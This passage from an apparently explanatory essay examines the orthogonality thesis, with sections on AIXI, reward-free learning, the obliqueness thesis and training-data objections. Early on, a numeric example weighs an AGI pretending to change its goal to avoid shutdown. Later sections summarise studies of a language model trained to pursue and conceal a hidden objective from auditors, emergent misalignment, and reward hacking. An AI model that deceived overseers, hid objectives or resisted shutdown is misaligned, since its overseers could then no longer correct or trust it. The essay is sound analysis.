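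An example with invented numbers shows why changing its goal can be an AGI's best choice. Suppose the AGI would make a million paperclips if nobody interfered. If it openly keeps its goal, there is a 90% chance that the programmers turn it off before it makes any, so it expects to make 100,000. If it really changes its goal, they leave it running and it makes 500,000. If it only pretends to change, and q is the chance that nobody finds out, it expects to make q × 1,000,000. Pretending is better than changing only if q is more than 50%. A more intelligent AGI might be better at deception, so its intelligence can affect whether it changes its goal, which is why Miller and colleagues see a conflict with orthogonality.

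Miller and colleagues argue that changing the original U can be one of the actions in π, the best policy under U. They offer this as an answer to an apparent paradox: no other policy can do better by U than π, so the AGI should have nothing to gain from changing U. They imagine a villain who can read an agent's utility function with a brain scanner and will destroy everything the agent values unless it adopts a different one. Behaving differently while keeping U would not be enough, because the villain responds to U itself. An agent will therefore usually change its goal only if it cares how others treat it and they can at least partly observe its goal.

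Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, gives a shorter example. A more powerful AI orders a paperclip maker to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the paperclip maker refuses, the other AI will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If it obeys, the other AI will make and maintain 10^17 paperclips. The paperclip maker obeys because that leads to more paperclips. Häggström notes that the threat works under causal and evidential decision theory, the two classical accounts of rational choice, but apparently not under functional decision theory, a newer account partly motivated by the hope of making agents immune to such blackmail.

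He also discusses an AI that gives up paperclips because it finds another goal worthier. He says its goal was always to maximise paperclips only until it found something better. That is a reasonable description of one machine. But if it were true of every machine anyone could build, it would not defend the weak form, because no possible agent would then have the goal of simply maximising paperclips.

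An agent that changes its goal can also end up opposing its original one. In another of Miller and colleagues' examples, a paperclip maker and a thumbtack maker form an alliance by each giving half weight to both products. They then meet a powerful AGI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and that threatens war unless they adopt its goal. They agree because, under their shared goal, the extra thumbtacks are worth more than the lost paperclips, and the original paperclip maker now hates paperclips. It could have prevented this by including in its first change a rule against any later change that was worse by its original goal.

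Matters are worse when many AGIs with the same technology compete and any that falls slightly behind dies. Let p be the share of an AGI's utility function that it devotes to influencing others, for example by making itself a trustworthy ally. If a higher p brings more resources and the AGIs cannot agree on a limit, p approaches 1, and they might all have almost the same goal. Miller and colleagues stress that this is only a possibility, because an aggressive AGI might do best among passive ones but badly among other aggressive ones, so the two kinds could coexist.

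Their conclusion depends on the environment. Let M(i, G, e) mean that an agent with intelligence i can have and keep goal G in environment e. Leaving aside their qualification "more or less", the strong thesis that they reject and the weak thesis that they accept are:

- strong: ∀e ∀i ∀G M(i, G, e)
- weak: ∀i ∀G ∃e M(i, G, e)

These two theses differ from Yudkowsky's strong and weak forms, since neither of them involves tractability or the extra difficulty of having a goal. An AGI far more powerful than anything else around it has nobody to reassure or bargain with, so it has no such reason to change. One environment like this is enough for their weak thesis. They accept one exception to both theses, Bostrom's example of a superintelligence that wants to be stupid.

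The same reasoning also supports the claim that, for every tractable goal, there is a possible agent that pursues it. A paperclip maker with no rivals would be one such agent. Even the AGI in the story was optimising paperclips when it decided to care about other things.

### Does self-reference break the thesis?

*Self-Reference Breaks the Orthogonality Thesis*, an online essay, argues that Armstrong's exception for goals about the agent's intelligence covers far more than he suggests. A powerful AI that wants to change the world is part of that world, so its model of the world has to include the AI itself. The essay concludes that every such AI falls under the exception.

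The argument divides the AI into a model that predicts the world, a value function that ranks outcomes and a search function that chooses actions. If the search function is much more capable than the model, it may find that corrupting the model is the easiest way to get a high score. This is a form of "wireheading", or tampering with one's own measure of success. If the model is more capable, it may mislead the search function into actions that make the model's predictions come true. According to the essay, the AI can avoid wireheading only if its values include not breaking its model, so its designers cannot give it just any values. The author explains in the comments that this limits which values can work in a very intelligent agent, not how intelligent an agent can be.

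One reader replied that an agent would protect its model anyway, because an accurate model helps it achieve almost anything, but admitted that the agent must already have a fairly good model to see this. Another objected that the essay treats parts of a machine as rival agents. To mislead the search function deliberately, the model would need a second, accurate picture of the world and a way to choose which false picture to present. It would then be a complete AI with its own model and search function, and it would have the same problem.

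A third reply was that wireheading shows the designers gave the machine the wrong goal. Suppose the three-day agent, whose best plan was to build twice and then produce 90 paperclips, could instead spend its time making its counter show a million. Tampering is the best plan if U is the number on the counter. But if U is the number of paperclips, the agent's model, which is still accurate, predicts that tampering will yield none, so the agent makes the 90. Miller and colleagues agree that a machine that tampers with its counter was pursuing a high reading all along. And if adding "don't break the model" to a machine's values leads to more paperclips, the machine is still optimising paperclips.

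The essay also conflates an agent's goal with its plans. A paperclip maker's plans have to refer to the paperclip maker, as a source of labour and perhaps of scrap metal, but its goal does not have to refer to it. Armstrong excludes only goals that intrinsically refer to the agent's intelligence.

The objection points to a gap in the theory. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that models such as AIXI place the agent outside its environment and tend not to represent the agent's reasoning about itself. These models therefore cannot settle whether self-reference causes a deeper problem. Häggström (2019), in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, lists self-referential contradictions among four possible weaknesses in this area and finds the criticisms "far from conclusive". Nobody in these exchanges derives a contradiction from an ordinary goal such as making paperclips.

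### The weak form with its exceptions written in

With the exceptions included, the weak form says that at least one possible agent, in at least one environment, optimises any goal that meets three conditions:

- T(G): the goal is tractable, counting only the search for outward actions.
- D(G): an agent can store the goal and check it with a reasonable amount of memory and time.
- R(G): the goal concerns results, and not how intelligent the agent is or how it reasons.

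In symbols, ∀G [T(G) ∧ D(G) ∧ R(G) → ∃a O(a, G)].

The inference still covers many goals, including making paperclips, making blankets and two of Bostrom's examples, counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and calculating the digits of pi. It also covers being nice to people, as long as someone offered a billion dollars to be nice could say what to do and do it.

The third condition also excludes some ordinary goals. For example, someone may want to help others out of kindness rather than for praise, and that goal is partly about the person's own reasons. The argument does not show that an agent could have such a goal, but it does not show that this is impossible either, and many people seem to have it. The argument still covers the simpler goal that others get help.

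The conditions also don't make the weak form true by definition, if defenders apply them before knowing which agents are possible. The second condition is the easiest to abuse, because someone could describe any goal that machines failed to keep as too hard to check. But "make paperclips" is short and paperclips are easy to count, so the weak form would be false if no possible machine could keep that goal.

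## What formal models and trained systems show that such agents exist?

Mathematical models describe agents that would pursue almost any goal a designer supplied, and researchers have trained real systems towards some very odd goals. But nobody has built a machine that makes paperclips for their own sake as effectively as highly paid people would make them.

### AIXI's decision rule

AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, describes an ideal agent that learns about an unknown world while collecting as much reward as it can. It acts in cycles, numbered from 1 to m. In cycle k it takes an action aₖ, and the environment returns an observation oₖ, such as a camera image, and a reward rₖ, which is a number. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives a one-line rule for choosing the action. Split into two parts, it is

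aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × w,

w = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), over all programs q for which W(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ.

The rule is easier to follow from the end:

- Each program q is a guess about how the world works. When the universal machine W, which can run any program, runs q on a list of actions, it prints the observations and rewards that would follow. (Hutter calls the machine U, but U already stands for the utility function here.)
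- ℓ(q) is the length of the program in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so AIXI favours simple guesses. It drops any program that contradicts what has happened so far, which is how it learns.
- The square brackets hold the total reward from now until the last cycle.
- The alternating max and Σ signs are the planning. At each future step AIXI assumes that it will take the best action, and it averages over what the world might do in response.

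Suppose AIXI has two buttons and two presses, and receives one unit of reward per paperclip. Only two programs fit its experience. In the first, which is 3 bits long, the left button makes one paperclip and the right button makes none. In the second, which is 5 bits long, the left button makes none and the right button makes ten. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so AIXI treats the first as 80% likely and the second as 20% likely.

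If it presses right first, there is a 20% chance that it gets ten paperclips and then ten more, and an 80% chance that it gets none, learns that the first program is correct, and makes one with the left button. It expects 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 1 = 4.8 paperclips. If it presses left first, it expects 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6. So it presses right first, even though that press will probably make nothing.

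Now suppose each paperclip brings a reward of −1 and the two programs keep their lengths. The expected reward is −2 for pressing right first and −0.8 for pressing left first, so AIXI presses left. It follows the same rule as before, and the goal enters that rule only through the rewards.

Armstrong uses this to argue that the thesis holds in the ideal case, because a designer could pair any measurable goal with a reward signal. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) explicitly separates an agent's parts, including its prior beliefs and utility function, and treats AIXI as the case where the utility function comes from reward.

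Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, replace the total reward with any continuous utility function over the agent's whole history of actions and inputs, and prove that an optimal policy exists. Without continuity, an optimal policy may not exist. Suppose an agent may press a button once, and pressing it at step t is worth 1 − 1/t. Waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. The weak form requires only competent pursuit, which is still possible here, since an agent that pressed at step 100 would get 0.99.

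### AIXI's limits

No computer can run AIXI, because doing so would require considering every possible program. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as the upper bound on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, but adds that neither AIXI nor the measure is computable. In 2012 Hutter called AIXI "limit-computable", meaning that an algorithm could produce a series of guesses that eventually settled on the right action, though nobody could tell when it had. Leike and Hutter's *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) showed that AIXI is not limit-computable by default.

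A variant of AIXI called AIXI-tl (Hutter writes AIXItl) is computable. Its designer sets a maximum program length l and a maximum time t per cycle. According to Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, AIXI-tl first searches through all proofs up to a certain length for programs that provably never overestimate their own expected reward. It discards those longer than l. In each cycle, it runs the remaining programs for up to t steps each and takes the action output by the one with the highest estimate. Hutter proves that AIXI-tl does at least as well, measured by these estimates, as any program within the length and time limits that has a short enough proof that it never overestimates its reward.

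The computing time per cycle is of order 2^l × t. If l is 100 bits, which is about a dozen characters of text, there are up to 2^100 programs to run. A computer that ran a billion billion of them per second would take about 40,000 years to choose one action. AIXI-tl therefore belongs in the design space, but we can learn little from it about machines of realistic size.

MC-AIXI-CTW is a more practical approximation of AIXI that can be run. Hutter reports that this single agent learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. It is an example of one learning method serving several goals, though at a low level of ability.

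AIXI-tl also has a limited range of possible goals. Yudkowsky points out that they can only be direct functions of its sensory data, such as a reward signal, and that it would be hard to give it the goal of creating huge diamonds in the world. If its reward came from a paperclip counter, it would pursue high readings rather than paperclips. Wyeth and Hutter's version allows a much wider range of goals, but its utility function still scores only what the agent does and perceives.

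AIXI-tl, like AIXI, is modeled as separate from its environment. The LessWrong Wiki's *The Problem with AIXI* points out that a physical AIXI-tl would be part of the world, which could affect it in ways the model does not represent. So AIXI and AIXI-tl are examples of the weak form for goals about their inputs, but not for goals about actual paperclips.

### Does AIXI's success depend on its machine?

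The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, much as the length of a sentence depends on the language. This hardly matters for prediction alone, because changing the machine changes the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no such bound holds for AIXI.

Leike and Hutter construct one machine on which every policy looks equally good to an AIXI with a finite lifetime. Another machine gives a very high weight to the hypothesis that any departure from a chosen policy leads to zero reward forever. AIXI then follows that policy as long as the policy's expected rewards stay well above zero. If the policy is always to press the left button, AIXI may never discover that the right button makes ten paperclips. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI can score close to the minimum on Legg and Hutter's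 measure if the measure uses a different machine from AIXI's.

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, generalizes this point. He writes f₁ for software, f₂ for whatever interprets it and f₃ for the world. The outcome is f₃(f₂(f₁)), so claims about how well f₁ performs on its own are subjective. He calls ignoring f₂ "computational dualism", after Descartes' separation of mind and body.

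In the abstract of *Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis*, Bennett turns the argument against the orthogonality thesis. He argues that the universal machine is a kind of body and that every body favours some goals over others. Intelligence therefore depends on a body that favours some goals, so he concludes that intelligence and goals are not independent. In another version of the abstract, the stated target is the "strong" orthogonality thesis.

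Bennett's argument is a good reason not to call AIXI the best possible agent for every goal. It also counts against the idea that one body could serve all goals equally well. But the weak form allows the designer to choose a different body for each goal, and the human body already works well enough for making paperclips. To refute the weak form, Bennett would have to show that for some tractable goal, no combination of body and software works. He suggests the opposite in his abstract, where he writes that every policy can be optimal given the right body.

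### Agents that can rewrite themselves

AIXI cannot change its own code, so it does not show whether an agent that can do so would keep its goal. Yudkowsky himself raises the possibility that every agent that reflects on itself must end up with one particular utility function, and that such agents would be far more capable than the rest.

Work on "tiling" agents addresses this by designing agents that build successors, or new versions of themselves, with the same goal, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. This is difficult because an agent has to rely on its successor's reasoning without checking every thought in advance. Yudkowsky reports that the most advanced designs, as of early 2017, were fully reflective, kept their preferences when they modified themselves, and could handle uncertainty about logical and mathematical facts. All of them left the choice of utility function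 open.

Their computing time was roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements they reasoned about. If the time were exactly 2^(2^n) steps for a statement of size n, a statement of size 5 would take about four billion steps, and one of size 6 about 18 billion billion.

Yudkowsky argues that these designs shift the burden of proof. Someone who thinks that all AIs will come to value sapient life must now say that researchers could find an efficient version of such a design for protecting sapient life, but not for making paperclips. That asymmetry would be surprising, and nothing in the designs suggests it. Still, the free choice of goal is a starting assumption of the designs. Some goals might be easier to preserve than others for an agent that had to take shortcuts, and a design with almost unlimited computing time would not show this. Tiling agents therefore counter the claim that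 self-reflection by itself must change an agent's goal, but they don't settle what would happen in a machine that someone could run.

### Learning first and choosing the goal later

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error, provides a more modest result that does not need impractical amounts of computation. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) asked whether an agent could explore a world with no reward and then plan well for any reward supplied later.

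The agent's world has S states and A actions, and an episode lasts H steps before the agent starts again. The chance of moving from one state to another depends only on the current state, the action and the step. The algorithm first finds ways to reach each state at each step. It then follows a random mixture of these routes, records what happens, and estimates the chance of each move. It can ignore states that are almost impossible to reach, because they hardly affect any plan's total reward.

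After exploration, the agent receives a reward function that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each action in each state at each step. It has to find a policy whose expected total reward is within ε of the best possible, using only its records. Jin and colleagues prove that, with high probability, it can do this for any number of reward functions after about

H⁵S²A/ε²

episodes of exploration, ignoring logarithmic factors and a term that matters less when ε is small. An adversary may even choose the reward functions after seeing earlier results.

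In a world with 10 states, 2 actions and 3 steps, there are 60 combinations of state, action and step to reward. Even if each reward is either 0 or 1, there are 2^60 possible reward functions, more than a billion billion, and one set of records is enough for all of them.

Preparing for every goal takes more data than learning one. Jin and colleagues show that any algorithm that prepares for every goal needs at least on the order of S²AH²/ε² episodes in the worst case. Learning a single reward known in advance takes about SAH²/ε² episodes, which is smaller by a factor of S, the number of states. By these figures, preparing for every goal with 100 states takes about as much data as learning 100 goals separately.

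This is close to a proof of the weak form for small worlds. The agent's knowledge of what leads to what does not depend on its goal, and a standard planning method turns that knowledge into a good policy for whichever goal the agent is given. Unlike AIXI's goals, these goals are about the state of the world, because the agent can see exactly which state it is in.

But the world has to be finite and small enough to list, and the agent must be able to restart after each episode and cannot alter its own goal. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) relaxes the first condition by describing states with features instead of listing them. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) gives a data requirement for such a setting that grows with d³H⁶/ε², where d is the number of features. Even so, these theorems cover a wide range of goals at a limited level of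 ability.

### Reward and skill in trained systems

Dung argues that existing AI research gives some reason to believe the thesis. In standard reinforcement learning, the designer specifies a reward function and the system learns to score as highly as possible on it. With a suitable method, a system can become excellent at collecting almost any reward that is not too rare to learn from. If a system's goal is whatever best characterises its pattern of behaviour, the reward seems to determine the goal. So goals and skill are independent, at least in systems of this kind.

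He finds further support in systems that skilfully pursue rewards their designers specified badly. Systems that play video games often find ways to score highly without playing as intended, for example by circling indefinitely to collect rewards. This takes skill, even though it looks stupid to a person who knows the point of the game.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, by Daniel Ziegler and colleagues, describes an especially clear example, an accident at OpenAI in 2019. The researchers were training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages in ways that people would rate highly, but a bug in a code change reversed the sign of the reward. They had told the human raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write nothing else. Its writing remained fluent. The researchers were asleep and didn't notice the problem until training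 had finished.

As in the three-day example, changing a sign made the same method serve the opposite end. But GPT-2 was weak by current standards and was only continuing short passages. The case shows a narrow goal at limited ability, and one could reasonably call it a habit of writing a certain way instead of a goal.

Dung is unsure how far the argument extends. A superintelligence would have to handle a wide range of difficult real-world tasks, and he leaves open whether many different reward functions could train a system to do this. Rewarding a system for circling in a video game teaches it to circle, but probably not to do chemistry or diplomacy. If only a few kinds of reward can produce broad ability, then broad ability limits a system's possible rewards and, indirectly, its goals. Dung also notes that the argument may not apply to systems trained in other ways. Some philosophers deny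 that a system trained purely on examples can have goals at all.

Language models suggest a possible answer to the first doubt. They get most of their broad ability from predicting text, and developers then adjust their behaviour with a much smaller amount of further training, known as fine-tuning. If fine-tuning could add an unusual objective, that objective would not have to produce the ability. This works only if the model really acquires the objective and keeps its ability.

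### A language model with a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues concentrated on the first of these. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second AI system that imitates human ratings. Marks and colleagues wanted a model that would do whatever it believed reward models would rate highly, even when it knew users would dislike it.

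Researchers invented 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as rating recipes more highly when they contain chocolate, however unsuitable, and marking down answers that recommend seeing a doctor. They trained a language model on many invented articles, memos and other documents that described these mistakes as real. They then used examples and reinforcement learning to train the model to exploit 47 of the mistakes, and held back the other 5.

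After this training, the model also exploited the remaining 5 substantially more often, although the training had never rewarded it for doing so. Merely learning 47 habits would not explain this increase. Marks and colleagues also gave the model several news articles, one of which reported a newly discovered mistake, such as favoring code blocks. When they then asked about a different article, for example one on solar panels, the model put a pointless code block in its answer.

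Marks and colleagues say that a model has an objective if it behaves consistently with pursuing it in many settings, including ones it did not meet in training. By this standard, they conclude that their model had the objective of pleasing reward models, though it could have had others. The code-block test resembles Kenton and colleagues' test for agents, because the model changed its behavior when it learned that a different action would now serve the same end.

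The researchers also trained the model to conceal its objective. In a mock audit, three teams with access to the model and its training data found the objective. A fourth team, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not.

These experiments measure the objective and not its effect on general ability. The model could still answer questions and apply a fact from one article while discussing another, so it kept some broad competence, though it may have lost some ability. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) have since released a copy of the model, and report in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* that it too had internalised the objective. Several of them had worked on the original, so this is not an independent check.

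This is a better example of the weak form than the 2019 bug, because the system is more broadly capable and adapts its behaviour to new information. But its objective is still fairly undemanding, since adding chocolate to a recipe takes no long-term planning and nobody tried to stop the model from doing it.

### Emergent misalignment

A study of harmful behaviour that Jan Betley and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026 gives better evidence about whether ability survives. They fine-tuned the language model GPT-4o only on insecure computer code, and it began to give harmful answers on subjects unrelated to programming. For example, it advised users to electrocute themselves and argued for exterminating humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

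In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in eight models whose weights anyone can download. They fine-tuned each model separately on 13 sets of bad examples. They tested the resulting 104 models for eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, flattery and dangerous advice, with 3,202 test items. To avoid counting what the training had directly taught, they left out test items on the same subject as the training data.

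Their measure is (r′ − r)/(1 − r), where r is the rate of a bad behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ is the rate afterwards. A rise from 20% to 60%, for example, scores 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model always behaves badly after fine-tuning. They tested general ability with science questions, school mathematics and instruction-following tasks. The table gives averages over the 13 sets of training data.

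| Model | Shift towards bad behaviour | Change in general ability (percentage points) | Change in share of coherent answers (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
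| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

The models mostly kept their abilities. Six of the eight stayed within 1.7 points of their earlier scores, and five of those improved slightly. Llama-3.3-70B is perhaps the clearest case, since it had the second-largest shift and lost very little ability. Ministral-3-14B had the largest shift but also the largest loss, and Domingues and colleagues warn that part of its apparent misalignment may just be incompetence.

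The last column is less favourable to the thesis. Most of the models gave incoherent answers noticeably more often, and Qwen3-8B did so even though its test scores rose. Domingues and colleagues regard this as a side effect of fine-tuning, because the models that lost the most coherence were not always those that behaved worst. But their measure of bad behaviour counts only coherent answers, so for some models it covers fewer answers, which may be unrepresentative.

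Qwen3.8-27B barely changed, possibly because its design is unusual and the fine-tuning method left a large part of the network untouched. One model that resists a harmful tendency does not count against the weak form.

It is doubtful that the models that did change had acquired a goal. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models that had identical scores on an older test, which measures misalignment with a single number. In 68% of these pairs, the two models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours, most often deception. If bad training data gave every model the same hostile goal, the models would probably behave more alike.

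The benchmark also scores each answer separately, so it does not test whether a model would try another way to cause harm if its first attempt failed, as an agent that aimed to harm people would. On this evidence, "a tendency to give harmful answers" describes the models better than "a goal of harming people".

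## Why is the weak form easier to defend than the strong form?

A paperclip maker that wasted nine tenths of its computing power would prove the weak form for paperclips as well as an efficient one would, because the weak form requires only that such an agent be possible. It would do little to support the strong form, which allows no waste beyond what the goal itself requires.

It helps to put a number on the waste. Let k(G) be the penalty for a goal G, meaning the cost of the cheapest agent that optimises G minus the cost of searching for good policies for G:

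k(G) = min C(a) − S(G), over every possible agent a that optimises G.

Let k(G) be the penalty for a goal G, meaning the extra computation that the most efficient agent with that goal uses beyond the search for good policies. If no possible agent optimises G, the penalty is infinite. The weak form is the claim that k(G) is finite for every tractable goal, and the strong form is the claim that k(G) never exceeds a small allowance c. Suppose the search for good paperclip policies takes 1,000 units of computation, and the most efficient agent that wants paperclips uses 10,000. The penalty is 9,000, which is finite but larger than c, so the weak form is true for paperclips and the strong form is false.

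| Claim | What would prove it | What would refute it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak form, for paperclips only | One agent that optimises paperclips, at any cost | A proof that no possible agent can optimise paperclips, although paid people can make them |
| Weak form, for every tractable goal | An agent for each such goal, at any cost | One tractable goal that no possible agent can optimise |
| Strong form | An agent for each such goal, at almost no extra cost | One tractable goal for which every possible agent pays a penalty |

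Nobody can build a machine for every tractable goal, so the general weak form needs an argument that also covers untried goals. The argument from paid workers is one, and Armstrong's challenge to critics is another. Critics who say that no efficient agent could have a particular goal must accept, besides the implausible claims about human societies, that no pattern of rewards and no evolutionary pressure could produce such an agent. Armstrong thinks we can treat the thesis as established in theory until somebody names a specific goal and gives strong reasons why no efficient agent could have it.

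That is a reasonable default for paperclips. It is less convincing for every goal at once, because there could be an exception that no one has found yet. Geraschenko suspects that high cognitive power restricts which goals are possible, and he expects that someone could prove theorems about this. A theorem that ruled out even one tractable goal would refute the general weak form.

Armstrong's challenge doesn't help the strong form, because a society that built a paperclip maker after a million years of work would have shown only that the penalty for pursuing that goal is finite. The case for the strong form is that an agent that knows how to achieve a goal needs almost nothing more to pursue it. The best procedure that paid people could use to find good policies for a goal would become an agent with that goal if it were also instructed to carry out whatever policy it returned. An opponent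 has to show that, for at least one goal, this fails in every possible design. One wasteful machine is not enough, because a better design might exist. The strong form is therefore hard to refute as well as hard to prove, and most objections to it give reasons to expect a penalty without proving that one exists.

Geraschenko mainly worries that people switch between versions of the thesis without noticing. He suspects that they defend a "true-but-useless" version and then use a "useful-but-implausible" one.

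### Do beliefs and values come apart?

Adding an instruction to a search procedure is easy only if an agent's knowledge and its goal are separate parts. In The Obliqueness Thesis, Jessica Taylor denies that they are separate. She calls a part of an agent orthogonal if it is basically independent of the agent's intelligence, and diagonal if it approaches a single point as intelligence increases. She thinks agents also have oblique parts, which change with intelligence without all ending up the same. She therefore rejects both the strong form and the Diagonality Thesis. She very roughly guesses that values are only 3 degrees away from diagonal, though she isn't sure what question this answers, and one reader guessed 60 degrees.

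Taylor argues that we often cannot tell from an agent's behaviour where its beliefs end and its values begin. Suppose one machine makes 4 paperclips on a sunny day and none on a rainy day, while another makes 3 on a rainy day and none on a sunny day. An agent that thinks sun and rain equally likely, and values all paperclips equally, scores the first machine at 0.5 × 4 = 2 and the second at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. A second agent thinks sun twice as likely as rain, but values paperclips made on sunny days half as much as those made on rainy days. It scores the machines at ⅔ × 4 × ½ = 1.33 and ⅓ × 3 = 1. Both agents choose the first machine, and they would agree about any other pair of machines. If we can redescribe some values as beliefs, and beliefs change as an agent learns, it is hard to see why values would stay fixed.

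Taylor uses this point against Yudkowsky's alien-payment example. Yudkowsky asks us to imagine people who believe aliens will pay them a fortune for paperclips, because it is awkward to imagine people with a strange desire for paperclips. But more intelligent people would revise their beliefs about what the aliens will reward. If the belief is a fair substitute for the desire, she thinks, the example supports obliqueness.

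This shows that two descriptions can fit one agent. The agent is equally good at producing paperclips under either description, so the weak form still holds.

Taylor has more confidence in an argument about consistency. An agent that prefers steel to copper, copper to tin, and tin to steel will pay a penny for each swap and end up with the metal it started with, three pence poorer. Such an agent cannot be very intelligent in practice, and an agent with little computing power cannot be perfectly consistent. Some kinds of preference therefore fit more naturally with some levels of intelligence than with others. Taylor thinks this contradicts the strong form and casts doubt even on the weak form.

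The objection to the weak form based on circular preferences seems misplaced. No utility function can score steel above copper, copper above tin and tin above steel, so these preferences are not a goal in the relevant sense. When Geraschenko raised circular preferences, Yudkowsky replied that arguments relying on orthogonality still work without them, because a paperclip maker should still be possible.

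Taylor also uses logical induction as a model of how a limited reasoner improves. This algorithm assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a betting market among computer programs. Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved, and the market may settle on almost any probability for them, much as different agents might have different goals. But these probabilities also shift over time to fit with the others. If a designer added symbols for how good each outcome is, the market would revise those too. Taylor finds no fixed part of the system that we could call its values.

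This is a good reason not to assume that every reasoner has a separate component for its goal. But a designer who wanted paperclips could leave the scoring rule out of the market. Logical induction is also far too slow to use in practice, so we can learn little from it about the most efficient agent for any goal.

### What happens when an agent's concepts change?

Taylor's objection about concepts is more troublesome. We state goals in terms of what we think exists, and more intelligent agents tend to correct their picture of what exists. Geraschenko's example is an agent that wants as much phlogiston as possible. Eighteenth-century chemists thought burning objects released this substance, but it does not exist. He asks whether such an agent differs from a paperclip maker, which might also start to interpret its goal loosely once it learned that static electricity can hold papers together.

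The two cases differ for the weak form, although Yudkowsky told him that he did not think they did. No policy produces any phlogiston, so that goal is intractable and the weak form does not cover it. Bent wire continues to exist whatever physicists discover about its atoms, so those discoveries do not make the goal of producing it intractable.

Taylor argues that the translation may still be awkward. She compares it to finding that a house has more rooms than you thought, connected in different ways, so that the old plan fits only if you distort it. She suspects that "paperclip" is most useful as a concept at roughly human intelligence and becomes less natural above that, so a much more intelligent agent would have to keep translating its new physics back into an old idea.

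In a later discussion, one reader pointed out that physics students don't usually change their tastes in art when they learn quantum mechanics. Another answered that losing belief in God can change a person's goals a great deal. Both seem right, which suggests that a change in someone's ideas affects a goal more when the goal is closely tied to those ideas.

A paid worker has the same translation problem. If aliens pay a superintelligent worker for paperclips, it also has to decide which arrangements of matter count. This effort is part of the difficulty of pursuing the goal, S(G). Wanting paperclips would add further difficulty only if translation were harder for the machine than for the worker. It might be, because the worker can ask the aliens what they meant, or send them a sample and see whether they pay, while a machine with nobody to ask may need a more detailed definition. So changing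 concepts give some reason to doubt the strong form, but they threaten the weak form only for goals that no longer make sense under the new concepts.

When a reader asked why she rejected complete convergence, Taylor herself gave the rough argument that paperclip makers seem possible and coherent. She was less sure how the parts of such an agent would stay coordinated over enormous distances.

### How much do generality and training data cost?

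In "Orthogonality is expensive", Beren Millidge objects on computational grounds. An agent that keeps its world model, goal and planning in separate parts can switch goals easily, but it has to search for a new plan each time it acts. Many trained systems instead learn directly from reward which action to take in each situation. They do most of the computation during training and can then choose an action in a single pass through the network. They also don't need to learn anything that doesn't affect their reward.

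In the three-day example, such a system would store the plan "build, build, produce". It would act faster than an agent that compared all eight plans. But if its owner wanted as few paperclips as possible, the stored plan would be the worst of the eight, because it makes the most, 90. Millidge concludes that full generality takes too many resources to be practical, and that real systems will fall at different points between specialists that need few resources and generalists that need many.

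These difficulties come from being able to switch goals, which neither the weak nor the strong form requires. A specialist whose habits all serve paperclip-making uses no resources to stay ready to make blankets, so specialisation may even help the strong form. The specialist still needs some ability to plan, because a machine with only stored habits would fail when conditions changed. But paid workers need to plan for the same reason, so planning is not an extra difficulty.

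Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, objects that the strong form overlooks training data. She argues that knowledge and skills are not neutral between goals, and that some goals would be much harder to instil because developers could not easily get the right data. She thinks Yudkowsky misses this because he still doesn't think of AI as deep learning, in which systems acquire most of their abilities from data.

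Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed that current methods can make an AI more competent at some goals than at others, and that a goal is harder to train if the available data cannot specify it well. But he distinguished how competently an AI pursues a goal from whether it tries to pursue it at all, and he took the strong form to be mainly about whether it tries.

That reading is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's comparison between paid and unpaid agents, which is about competence. A better reply distinguishes two ways that data can be scarce. If the goal is a healthy forest in 200 years, there is little data on which policies work, because each full trial takes two centuries. Paid foresters would have the same problem, so it is part of what makes the goal itself difficult.

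The other kind of scarcity affects only someone who wants to train a machine to care about the forest. Whether it counts against the strong form depends on how the claim is worded. An earlier version of Yudkowsky's article said there was no extra difficulty in "creating" such an agent, and Belrose's objection would apply directly to that. The current version refers to "the existence of" such an agent, which allows for an agent that is hard to train but thinks as efficiently as any other once it exists.

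Scarce data does not undermine the weak form, because the space of possible agents includes ones that no developer could train with the data now available. It also includes agents that need no human examples. AlphaZero, for example, learned to play board games from simulated games alone.

### Could only some goals survive self-improvement?

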